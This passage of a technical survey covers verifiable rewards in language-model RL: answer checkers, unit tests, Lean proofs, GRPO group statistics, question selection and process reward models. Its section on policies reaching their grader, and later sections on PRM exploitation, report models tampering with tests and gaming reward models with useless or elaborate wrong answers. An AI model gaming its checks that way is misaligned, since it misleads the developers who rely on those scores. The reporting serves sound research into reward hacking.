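Some mismatches have no general fix. Whether 1 + 3.14 equals 1 + π depends on the question, since one exercise may ask for an approximation and another for an exact value (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026, *AutoVerifier*). Making the checker more lenient can also make models worse at following the answer format. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a checker that took the last number in the text if the model hadn't boxed an answer, and their models gradually stopped boxing answers. A strict checker that gave rewards only for boxed answers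 ended this drift without lowering accuracy.

Cleaning up whitespace and punctuation takes almost no compute, so it should come first. The next step is to have a model recheck the answers that the rule checker rejected. TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, checks only those answers. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy while making each training step 6% longer, although nobody has published its false positive rate. A more accurate verifier doesn't always make the trained model much better. xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify at grading answers but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

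A developer can also use the second opinion to estimate the false negative rate during training, as Cai and colleagues do. Suppose the rule checker accepts 400 of the tutor's answers and rejects 600. The developer sends a random 60 of the rejected answers to a small verifier, which accepts 6. Applying that proportion to all 600 gives about 60 wrongly rejected answers, so the estimated rate is 60/(400 + 60), or 13%. This assumes that all 400 accepted answers are correct, which is reasonable for a rule checker, and any errors the small verifier makes will affect the estimate. Gupta and Joshi put the gain from correcting the training signal in this way at 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

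### Unit tests

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A function that should identify leap years might have tests for 2023 and 2024. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by four passes both but wrongly classifies 1900 as a leap year. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests like these, which never exercise some of the relevant code, from tests that run the right code but accept behaviour that only looks correct.

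Weak tests are common. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success rates on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. The original tests of MBPP, a similar set, passed 15.3% of one model's programs that a longer suite rejected. But on inspection only about half of such programs were wrong, so the longer suite was also rejecting correct programs.

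Larger tasks are harder to test. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, the model writes a patch (a change to the code), and the project's own tests determine whether it passes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a known-bad patch passed on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The November 2026 version of that audit, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), lowers the figure to 22.4%, or 11 of 49 tasks. Rajan compared every passing patch with the project's real fix and found that the supposedly bad patches were correct on three of the original 14 tasks.

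How often an attacker fools the tests depends heavily on the model used. The rate rose to 57.8% with a stronger model that could see part of the real fix. A policy in training can't see this, and the rate was 32.0% when Rajan withheld it. A patch can also differ from the real fix and still be valid. If we count only differences on inputs that the problem description mentions, the original attacker fooled the tests on 8.2% of tasks and the stronger one on 21.8%. All these figures come from 49 tasks in two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

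Rajan's audit of real training data is more informative for a developer, because nobody was deliberately trying to fool the tests. The data consisted of attempts that others had kept because their patches passed, and had used to fine-tune a coding model. Of 873 attempts that Rajan ran alongside the real fix for comparison, 19.4% behaved differently on a case from the problem description, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. Two other training sets had rates of 5.4% and 2.3%, and no person checked these verdicts.

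Tests also reject some correct programs. Rajan cites two audits by OpenAI. The first found that at least 59.4% of a group of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark, even if the 362 tasks outside this group are sound. The second estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, are broken.

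Repairing a benchmark of this kind takes a lot of work. SWE-bench Pro V2 repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks, which took 404 engineer-hours, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then tried to get bad patches past the tests on 100 tasks from the repaired version and still succeeded on 23.

Language models can write the missing tests more cheaply, but their tests also need checking. In Rajan's experiment, the correct fix failed 61.9% of the new tests that had a clear outcome. A model judge then rated the repairs successful on seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. An earlier version of the audit reported nine successful repairs out of 11, and Gupta and Joshi repeat that result along with its cost of $3.60. A new test should therefore be accepted only if it passes on the correct fix and fails on the wrong patch. Using this rule, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of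 324 wrong patches in one training set.

It isn't clear how much a model improves when it is trained with better tests. Training on Zhang's incomplete tests barely affected accuracy on other problems, but Arctic-SWE, a project Rajan cites, strengthened the tests in three larger collections and reported gains from training.

### Formal proofs

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. For mathematics, this removes the main weakness of answer matching, which rewards a correct answer even when the steps are wrong. The remaining weakness is that the statement being proved may not be the one the developer intended. Suppose a developer wants a proof that x = 2 if x² = 4 and x > 0, but types x > 3 by mistake. No number satisfies both x² = 4 and x > 3, so any conclusion follows from them, and the model can earn its reward by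 showing that the conditions contradict each other, without solving the intended problem.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five Lean benchmarks in 2026 and, as Gupta and Joshi report, recorded 4,833 findings, 398 of which they could prove mechanically. Some statements were vacuous, which inflates models' scores, while others were impossible to prove, which lowers them. The software around the checker can also fail. Rajan found a task whose grader accepted a Lean proof even though the submission had interfered with the checking.

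Automatically translating ordinary questions into formal statements lets proof checking cover more problems, but it adds translation errors. *JURY-RL* (2026) takes the policy's most common answer to a question, translates it and rewards it only if Lean accepts a proof. The check's precision was 84.5%, but models trained with it did about as well as models trained on the true answers, averaging 35.40 in one case compared with 35.56.

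### How rare success starves training

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. If the policy solves a question with probability $p$ and gives $G$ independent answers, the chance of such a uniform group is

$$D(p, G) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight answers per question, the success rate makes an enormous difference.

| Success rate | Uniform groups (%) | Groups generated per useful group |
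|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2 | 125 |
| 1% | 92.3 | 13 |
| 10% | 43.0 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 43.0 | 1.8 |

At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups contain no success, so the developer must sample 13 groups on average to get one the policy can learn from.

The average success rate over a set of questions can hide this problem. If the tutor always solves half the questions and never solves the other half, its average is 50%, but every group is uniform. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed something close to this in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, with Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model's average success rate was about 25%. With four answers per question, 32% of groups would be uniform if every question were equally hard, but in one training run 69% were.

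Larger groups help if success is only moderately rare. Nie and colleagues trained a model that started at 25.5% accuracy. It reached 28.4% with four answers per question and 81.7% with eight. They also tried replacing the group average with a fixed reference, so that a right answer always gets +1 and a wrong one −1. Training then lowers the probability of wrong answers even when every answer in the group is wrong. With the fixed reference, accuracy reached 73.8% with four answers and 85.8% with eight.

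If a model's success rate is close to zero, larger groups help very little. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) trained models on visual sudoku puzzles. For a model without prior reinforcement learning on easier puzzles, 99.7% of groups on the hardest set were uniform, and every answer in those groups was wrong. Sampling four times as many answers per puzzle reduced that share by only half a percentage point. After training on easier puzzles, 54.7% of groups were uniform, and the same increase in group size cut that share by 21.3 points.

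### A rule for choosing questions

These results support a rule of thumb of training mostly on questions that the current policy solves between about a third and two-thirds of the time. The theory of learning speed also supports this, because progress is fastest at a success rate of 50%.

*ScRPO* (2025) tested different cut-offs with two models and got the best results by training only on questions with a success rate between 0.33 and 0.66. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared five success-rate bands centred on 50%. All five led to higher average scores on five maths benchmarks than unfiltered GRPO, while off-centre bands led to lower scores than no filter.

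Singh and colleagues ran the most careful test, fixing their hypotheses in advance and giving each method the same computing budget. At each step, their method predicted the policy's success rate on 24 candidate questions, then trained on the six closest to 50% and two others chosen at random. Accuracy was 1.7 points higher than with ordinary GRPO for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points higher for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In five of six tests, the gains appeared where the model was likely to fail most of the candidates. The gains also came early in training, and ordinary GRPO with double the initial learning rate was within half a point of the method's accuracy. Selecting questions this way therefore saves computing, but is unlikely to improve the final model much.

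The success rates need to be measured again during the run because they change. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), 58.5% of the questions that started with a success rate between 0.375 and 0.625 were still in that range after 100 steps, and 20.7% were at the end of the run.

Questions below the band are harder to handle. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B failed 147 of 2,000 competition problems in all 64 attempts, and according to *POPE* (2026), larger batches and longer runs don't help with such problems. Partial credit sometimes helps. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), training on programming tasks failed when only a program that passed every test earned a reward. Rewarding the share of tests passed got the model started, but its progress soon levelled off. Switching from that reward to the all-or-nothing one worked better than using either alone.

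Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, offer a way to predict whether a model will learn a rare behavior during training. They trained small models on puzzle games in which the right move was sometimes to abandon a tool that usually works. Before each run, they calculated how many groups should contain at least one success with this rare move. When they expected about 35 such groups, the model had a 50% chance of learning the move. The chance was 10% with 10 expected groups and 90% with 80.

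A tutor with a 1% success rate and eight answers per question would need about 450 groups to get 35 successful ones. This figure is only illustrative, because the threshold of 35 changed with the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. Counting successful groups was more reliable than any particular threshold, and it matters when choosing a group size. With the same 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned the move in groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did in groups of 256. This doesn't conflict with Nie and colleagues' result, because their larger groups also increased the total number of answers.

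A workable success rate doesn't guarantee learning either. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identified hard questions on which models' success rates stayed below 10% even though some of their answers earned rewards. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that such questions produced a usable group 2.14 times per run on average, compared with 3.13 times for hard questions that the model did learn. The paper concludes that a lack of usable groups doesn't explain the failure by itself.

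### What a run costs

Experiments with small models take little compute. Singh and colleagues completed 1,668 runs on models of up to 4 billion parameters in 1,468 GPU-hours, an average of less than one GPU-hour each. One ordinary GRPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model generated 12.25 million tokens and made 584 updates in 0.43 hours on an H200 GPU, with the updates taking 61% of that time. Cai and colleagues used servers with eight A100 GPUs for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

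Training costs rise quickly with model size. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the published frontier as a 32-billion-parameter model trained on dozens of GPUs for two weeks. Even with only two dozen GPUs, that is about 8,000 GPU-hours. At this scale, the share of uniform groups noticeably affects the cost.

### When the policy can reach its grader

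A check is exact only as long as the model can't change it. A model that runs code during training may be able to access the tests, the stored score or the grading program, which would let it earn the reward without doing the task.

Most models don't readily learn to tamper with their tests. In Khalifa and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi summarise, two of eight models learned to do so during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned six models on examples from another model, 1.2% of which contained tampering. Two of the six began to tamper within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the examples by true success instead of by reward prevented this.

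When a model rarely earns reward by solving the task, GRPO gets few useful groups and the model becomes more likely to tamper with its grader. Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes policies that try to tamper and fail, return to the task, and later tamper successfully. One of their models tampered in 99.9% of its rollouts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Lowering the reward for rollouts whose internal activity resembled a shortcut cut the tampering to 24.9% and raised the success rate to 12.0%.

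The model's ability also matters, since a weak model may never find the exploit. Among 13 frontier models using software tools, exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Hardening the graders in that study cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering success on the tasks. The harm may also spread beyond the original task. Rajan notes that models that learned reward hacking in real coding environments went on to misbehave more broadly.

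### The dispute over random rewards

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards raise the scores of Qwen's maths models. Shao and colleagues, who reported the gains, attribute them to clipping, which limits how much each update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't fall below 0.72, but clipping never restricts its increase, because it can rise by only 11% before reaching 1. A token with a probability of 0.1 is restricted in both directions, to between 0.08 and 0.12. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does often, such as Qwen's reasoning in code.

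*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it presents a calculation that the clipping effect is too small to provide a useful signal, and it reports gains in strong models outside the Qwen family. The same paper also cites researchers who attribute the gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation. Their own random-reward runs didn't improve consistently and sometimes got worse.

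Qwen can complete test problems from memory, which suggests contamination, meaning that the problems were in its pre-training data. Two other results support this explanation. On a benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains, and the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. However, contamination can't easily explain gains in other model families, and the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping, so more than one explanation may be right. A developer can avoid the problem by training a second copy of the model on random rewards, testing both copies on problems published after pre-training, and crediting the check only with the difference between their results.

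### New ability, or better use of the old one

Researchers also disagree about how training with correct rewards changes a model. They usually measure the change with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is right. Pass@1 is the model's ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large $k$ indicates which problems it can solve at all.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100. Suppose the untrained tutor solves question A 50% of the time and question B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and never solves B. Average pass@1 has risen from 26% to 47.5%, but average pass@100 has fallen from about 93% to 50%.

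In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during RLVR, and that trained models used lines of reasoning the base model could already produce. Six algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did add new ways of reasoning. On this view, RLVR increases the frequency of good answers that the model could already give.

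Later work supports parts of this. Nie and colleagues' fixed-reference method raised pass@1 by 11.9 points but pass@100 by only 2.2. Sharpening without training can also improve results substantially. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling gives 84% and 16%. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Karan and Du sampled whole answers from a base model sharpened this way and came close to GRPO's results on MATH-500.

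The main evidence on the other side comes from longer training and harder questions. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, and reported success on some that the starting model had failed on every attempt. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) extended training on hard problems alone from 512 to 2,048 steps. Pass@128 rose steadily on problems that the base model had never solved, but the model lost the ability to solve easier ones, so an overall pass@k score would show only the decline.

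*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that RLVR improves small steps the model can already do until it can chain them into solutions it could not produce before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR stalls because, when a problem is just beyond the model's ability, every sampled answer in the group fails and training gets no signal. If that is correct, the limit Yue and colleagues measured comes from the usual choice of questions and budget, and increasing difficulty gradually could raise it.

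Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle experiments fit this explanation best. With their normal budget, none of 90 runs learned the rarest moves, and training made those moves rarer still. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned one of them, almost exactly as expected from the count of successful groups. One successful run also applied what it had learned to a rule on which it had never tried the right move in training. These were tiny models in an artificial world, but the experiments show that the same algorithm can sharpen existing behavior or discover new behavior, depending on how often it rewards a success.

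The disagreement is also partly about what counts as new. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem fails 128 times in a row in 88% of cases, so a problem described as "never solved" is often one the model solves rarely. Under ordinary budgets, the evidence favours sharpening as the main effect. That may be enough for the maths tutor, because a student sees one answer and doesn't benefit from a correct answer that the tutor would give once in a hundred attempts.

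## Feedback on each step

An outcome reward gives every line of an answer the same credit and provides no training signal when every rollout fails. Scoring each step could help with both problems by identifying which line went wrong and giving partial credit for a good start. But developers first have to decide what the score should measure and then pay for the labels, and policies quickly learn to exploit flaws in such scores.

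### Two meanings of a step score

A step score can measure whether a step is correct, meaning that it follows from the question and the earlier steps. It can also measure whether the step raises the chance of reaching the right answer. For the second meaning, let $V(s_t)$ be the probability that an answer ends correctly if the policy continues from the first $t$ steps. The progress made by step $t$ is then

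$$\mathrm{progress}_t = V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

Suppose the tutor has to find the price of an £80 coat after a 25% reduction and then a 10% reduction. The right answer is £54. The table uses invented percentages to illustrate how far apart the two scores can be.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The coat costs £80 before the sale" | Yes | 60% → 60% | 0 |
| "A quarter of 80 is 20, so it now costs £60" | Yes | 60% → 85% | +0.25 |
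| "A quarter of 80 is 25", a slip the tutor usually corrects in the next line | No | 60% → 50% | −0.10 |
| "The two reductions add up to 35%", a mistake it rarely corrects | No | 60% → 5% | −0.55 |
| A second mistake that happens to cancel an earlier one | No | 5% → 95% | +0.90 |

The first line is true but useless. A correctness score gives it full marks, so the tutor could earn a high score by writing only lines like it. The corrected slip did little harm, but a correctness score marks it as a failure, which could make the tutor less likely to try an idea and then check it. The progress score handles both cases sensibly, but it gives its highest mark to the cancelling mistake, which a maths teacher would not accept.

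Progress scores also have a useful property when added up. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total over an answer with $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{progress}_t = V(s_T) - V(s_0) = r - V(s_0)$$

where $r$ is the outcome reward. The tutor can't raise this total by adding lines. If the reward were the level $V(s_t)$ at each step instead of the change, ten useless lines at 60% would add 6 to the total. This protection assumes that the estimates of $V$ are right, and a trained PRM only approximates them.

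Developers often combine a PRM's step scores into a single reward for the answer. Multiplying the scores penalises answers with more steps. Five steps scored 0.98 each give 0.90, while twenty give 0.67. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) choose how to combine the scores based on what they mean. They use the last score from Skywork's PRM because it estimates the chance of success, and the lowest score from Qwen's because that PRM is meant to find the first wrong step.

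Step-level feedback also requires an answer that can be divided into steps. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, point out that the right division depends on the task, and that step scores can miss an error that runs across several steps when each one looks correct. The tutor might define $x$ as a price in pounds and later treat it as a price in pence, though no single line is false. Wang and colleagues instead score the whole reasoning text for confidence, relevance and coherence. When they used these scores to choose among Llama-3.1-8B's answers, accuracy rose from 67.17% to 78.57%. The coherence score alone gave 78.55%, so almost all of the gain came from the coherence judge, a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

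### Where step labels come from

Human annotators can judge correctness directly by reading an answer line by line and marking the first mistake, but they are slow. At an assumed 30 seconds per step, 800,000 labels would take about 6,700 hours. Annotators also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, the best-known human-labelled set, are wrong.

Developers can score steps using an answer key instead of an annotator. A model continues the answer several times from each step, and the share of continuations that end correctly estimates $V$. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) popularised this method. With 8 continuations per step, a 20-step answer requires 160 continuations. Those from later steps are shorter, so the total text is about as long as 76 full answers.

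The estimates are also noisy. With $K$ continuations, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{K}}$$

which is 0.18 when the true chance is one half and $K$ is 8. Progress is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.25. The corrected slip in the table lowered the chance by only 0.10, which would be invisible. Reducing the error of each progress score to 0.05 would take 200 continuations per step, or 4,000 per answer.

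A developer who needs only the first serious mistake can use binary search to look for it, as Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) do in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. They have the model continue from the middle of the answer, then search the later half if it can still succeed and the earlier half if it can't. Twenty steps need at most five checks, or 40 continuations at eight per check. The search assumes that the model can't recover after the mistake, which isn't true of a self-correcting tutor.

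The third source is a model judge that reads the answer and marks each step. It takes one or a few calls per answer and, like a person, can judge correctness without waiting for the final result. However, the judge's biases carry over into the labels. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) proposes a method that needs even fewer resources, with no labels and no PRM training. A second model reads the answer, and its probabilities supply a reward for each token.

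| Source | What it measures | Cost for a 20-step answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Usually correctness | Up to 20 human judgements | Labour, and some wrong labels |
| Repeated continuations | Chance of success | 160 continuations at 8 per step | Noise, and dependence on the model that continues |
| Model judges | Usually correctness | One or a few calls | Biases that a policy may learn to exploit |

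### From the first comparisons to DeepSeek-R1

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, using the school maths problems in GSM8K. Outcome feedback produced about as many right answers as process feedback and needed fewer labels. But to get reliably correct steps, the researchers needed either process labels or a reward model whose scores resembled them. Their best methods cut the rate of wrong final answers from 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

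For a tutor that has to show valid steps, that second figure matters more than the first. But *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a gain in final answers too. OpenAI collected PRM800K for the study, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on steps from 75,000 answers. The researchers generated 1,860 answers to each of 500 competition problems and used different methods to pick the best one. The PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote.

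In that experiment, OpenAI used the PRM to select answers, not to train the policy, so the policy couldn't learn which errors the PRM would accept. The two reward models were trained on different sets of answers, although a smaller controlled test also favoured step labels.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Qwen (2025) compared sources of step labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. PRMs trained on human labels were best at finding mistaken steps, despite having the least data, followed by those trained on a model judge's labels and then those trained on labels from repeated continuations. The team also warned against evaluating PRMs by how well they select right answers, because a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. Among their model's solutions with right answers, about 5% had a faulty step on GSM8K and 43% did on the much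 harder Omni-MATH. A PRM that correctly rejects these solutions does worse on the usual selection test. To reduce labelling errors, the team kept only the training examples on which the judge and the continuations agreed on where the error was. Three of the training studies described later in this section use the resulting model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid step labels altogether in PRIME, short for *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. They train a language model $\pi_\phi$ to tell right answers from wrong ones, and define its score for an answer as

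$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The score of the whole answer is split into one term per token, which serves as that token's reward. Since the only labels used mark answers as right or wrong, the developer can keep updating the process reward model (PRM) on fresh rollouts. These updates matter because a fixed PRM loses accuracy as the policy changes, as Gupta and Joshi note, citing the same paper. In the main comparison, PRIME reached the training reward of an outcome-only run in 40% of the steps and finished 6.9% higher.

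In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) asked which model should continue from each step when measuring progress. If the policy itself continues, exact progress scores make updates less noisy but leave their average direction the same as with the outcome reward. A very strong model recovers from any mistake and a very weak one fails from every step, so neither model's scores separate good steps from bad ones. The best choice is a model of intermediate strength that differs enough from the policy to distinguish the policy's good steps from its bad ones. The researchers reported that, with suitable models, training needed five to six times fewer samples than with an outcome reward model and improved accuracy by more than 6%.

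DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model without a process reward model (PRM). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since model labels may be unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Third, using a PRM as a reward leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the pipeline. The team found PRMs good at ranking finished answers and guiding search, but thought their benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the extra computing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that checks on maths and code may already have given R1 enough signal.

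### Whether outcome data is harder to learn from

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than learning from step rewards. This result challenges the usual argument for step feedback, which is that one score at the end of twenty steps carries too little information to show which step deserves it.

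Jia and colleagues show that when data collected from one policy is used to improve another, the error depends on the ratio between the two policies' probabilities at single steps and on a polynomial in the number of steps, instead of on the product of the ratios over the whole answer. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the better policy is twice as likely as the old one to take some good action. The ratio at each step is 2, but a whole good answer is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely under the better policy. If the error depended on that product, the old data would seem to contain almost nothing useful about the better policy.

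The proof has assumptions that matter in practice. The existing data must cover the situations a good policy would reach and the actions it would choose. The total reward, which is all the learner sees, must be a sum of step rewards. The class of functions the learner considers must contain the true reward. A polynomial factor can also be large; if it were the square of the number of steps, 20 steps would mean 400 times as much data. The theorem is about how much data an ideal learner needs, so GRPO could still fail to extract the information.

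The coverage assumption fails when the policy never solves a problem, because no method can learn which step was promising when every reward is zero. Where its assumptions hold, the result implies that the question is about the algorithm rather than the data. Jia and colleagues also prove that progress, meaning the change in success probability under any policy, is a valid step reward that developers can derive from outcomes.

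GRPO already does a little of this. Suppose four of the tutor's eight rollouts begin with the same line and three of those four are right. The average reward for that line is 0.75, which is an estimate of $V$ from four continuations. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with outcome rewards is equivalent to training with a PRM built from such averages. According to the same paper, the update can lower the probability of a beginning that had a high average reward, because some beginnings occur in many rollouts and others in few. Correcting for this imbalance roughly doubled training speed and raised validation accuracy.

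### Rewarding progress on long tasks

Step rewards can help most when a task has many parts. If a policy completes each part with probability 0.8, it completes a 20-part task 1.2% of the time. Under an outcome reward, every failed attempt earns zero, whether it failed at part 1 or part 20.

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, pay the policy for intermediate results instead. They take one reference solution and extract its main results as a list of points, the last being the final answer. As the policy works, a program or a model judge counts how many of these points it has reached. If $\phi(s_t)$ is the count after segment $t$, the reward for the next segment is

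$$\hat r_t = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$$

Under a plain count of points reached, a tutor that solved a problem by a shorter route would miss several points and could score lower than one that followed the reference closely and then failed. Fu and colleagues therefore give credit for any point that later results have made unnecessary, so reaching the final answer by any route counts as reaching all $n$ points.

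This rule also ensures that the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The segment rewards add up to $\phi(s_T)$, the final count, because the intermediate terms cancel. That count can't exceed $n$, and it equals $n$ only if the policy has reached the answer. So the policies with the highest expected total are exactly those that always reach the answer, which are also the best under the outcome reward.

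The argument depends on the assumption that some policy can reach the answer with certainty. Suppose a problem has 10 points and the tutor can learn no such policy. Method A solves the problem 10% of the time and otherwise reaches no points, so it averages 1 point. Method B always reaches 9 points but never the answer, so it averages 9. The outcome reward favours A and point matching favours B. Standard potential-based shaping, an older technique from reinforcement learning, avoids this conflict by taking back the partial credit when an attempt fails. Fu and colleagues deliberately keep the credit because it is the only signal on very hard problems.

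They tested the method on GSM-Infinite, which generates maths problems of adjustable length. All runs started from Qwen3-1.7B and used 400 million training tokens. The table shows success rates for problems of three lengths.

| Training reward | Length 8 (%) | Length 16 (%) | Length 24 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Final answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Gemini judges whether each segment is consistent | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
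| Gemini counts points reached, one reward per answer | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Gemini counts points reached, one reward per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

The experiments here tested two kinds of step score, one for correctness and one for progress, each assigned by a Gemini model. Training with correctness scores worked worse than training without step feedback, while progress scores made it possible to learn the long problems. Part of that advantage must come from the reference solution, which the progress judge used. On short problems, step feedback helped little, and the best result, 82.8%, came from another method, which rewards reasoning that makes the reference solution more probable.

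The results on ordinary competition maths are less impressive. After training on a set of hard problems, point matching scored 37.9% on HMMT 2025, compared with 35.4% for GRPO, but 53.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 56.0% for GRPO. However, it beat every other method tested on problems that the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed in all 16 attempts. Training with a limit of 4,000 tokens worked better than training with 8,000, even when the test allowed 16,000. Fu and colleagues think the longer limit made success barely possible, so the policy learned to guess early and stop.

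The judge has to count points accurately, and Fu and colleagues suggest a way to check this without human labels. A developer gives the policy longer and longer beginnings of the reference solution and measures how often it completes the solution correctly. That success rate should rise with the judge's count. The prompt Fu and colleagues chose reached a rank correlation of 0.856, compared with 0.768 for a standard rubric prompt.

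Step rewards can also help agents that use tools, at least early in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with an outcome reward and a judge's score for each turn. When the weight on the turn scores was fixed, those scores kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped without producing a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. With that change, the agent's score on the Fine Cut task type rose by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcome rewards alone. On the other three task types, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.568 and 0.559.

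### What policies learn from a PRM

Training directly on PRM scores often fails badly. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems. The model scored 71.11% on GSM8K when trained with an exact check, and 31.16% when the product of the PRM's step scores was the only reward. With a 7-billion-parameter policy the two runs were almost equal, at 92.33% and 92.00%, so the damage depends heavily on the model. When Singh and colleagues used the same Qwen PRM, their policy stopped putting its answers in a box and accuracy fell to 4.3%, about 37 points below ordinary GRPO.

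Tiwari and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model against two PRMs on AIME 2024, and each PRM failed in a way that fits what its score measures. With Qwen's PRM, which checks for wrong steps, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which is true but useless.

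With Skywork's PRM, which estimates the chance of success, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. Reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from wording, the researchers had a model rephrase the trained policy's answers to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. Wording therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but the low accuracy in training suggests that little of it was better mathematics. The problems were very hard for such a small model, so it had few ways to earn reward through correct reasoning.

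Tests before training had given little warning. Rephrasing ordinary answers changed both PRMs' scores by less than 0.1 in most cases. Qwen's PRM also resisted a direct attack, a search for token strings that raise a wrong solution's score. The same attack raised the small Skywork PRM's score from 0.237 to 0.954. There was one hint of the problem with Qwen's PRM in a simple test, where deleting the question lowered its average score by only 0.07.

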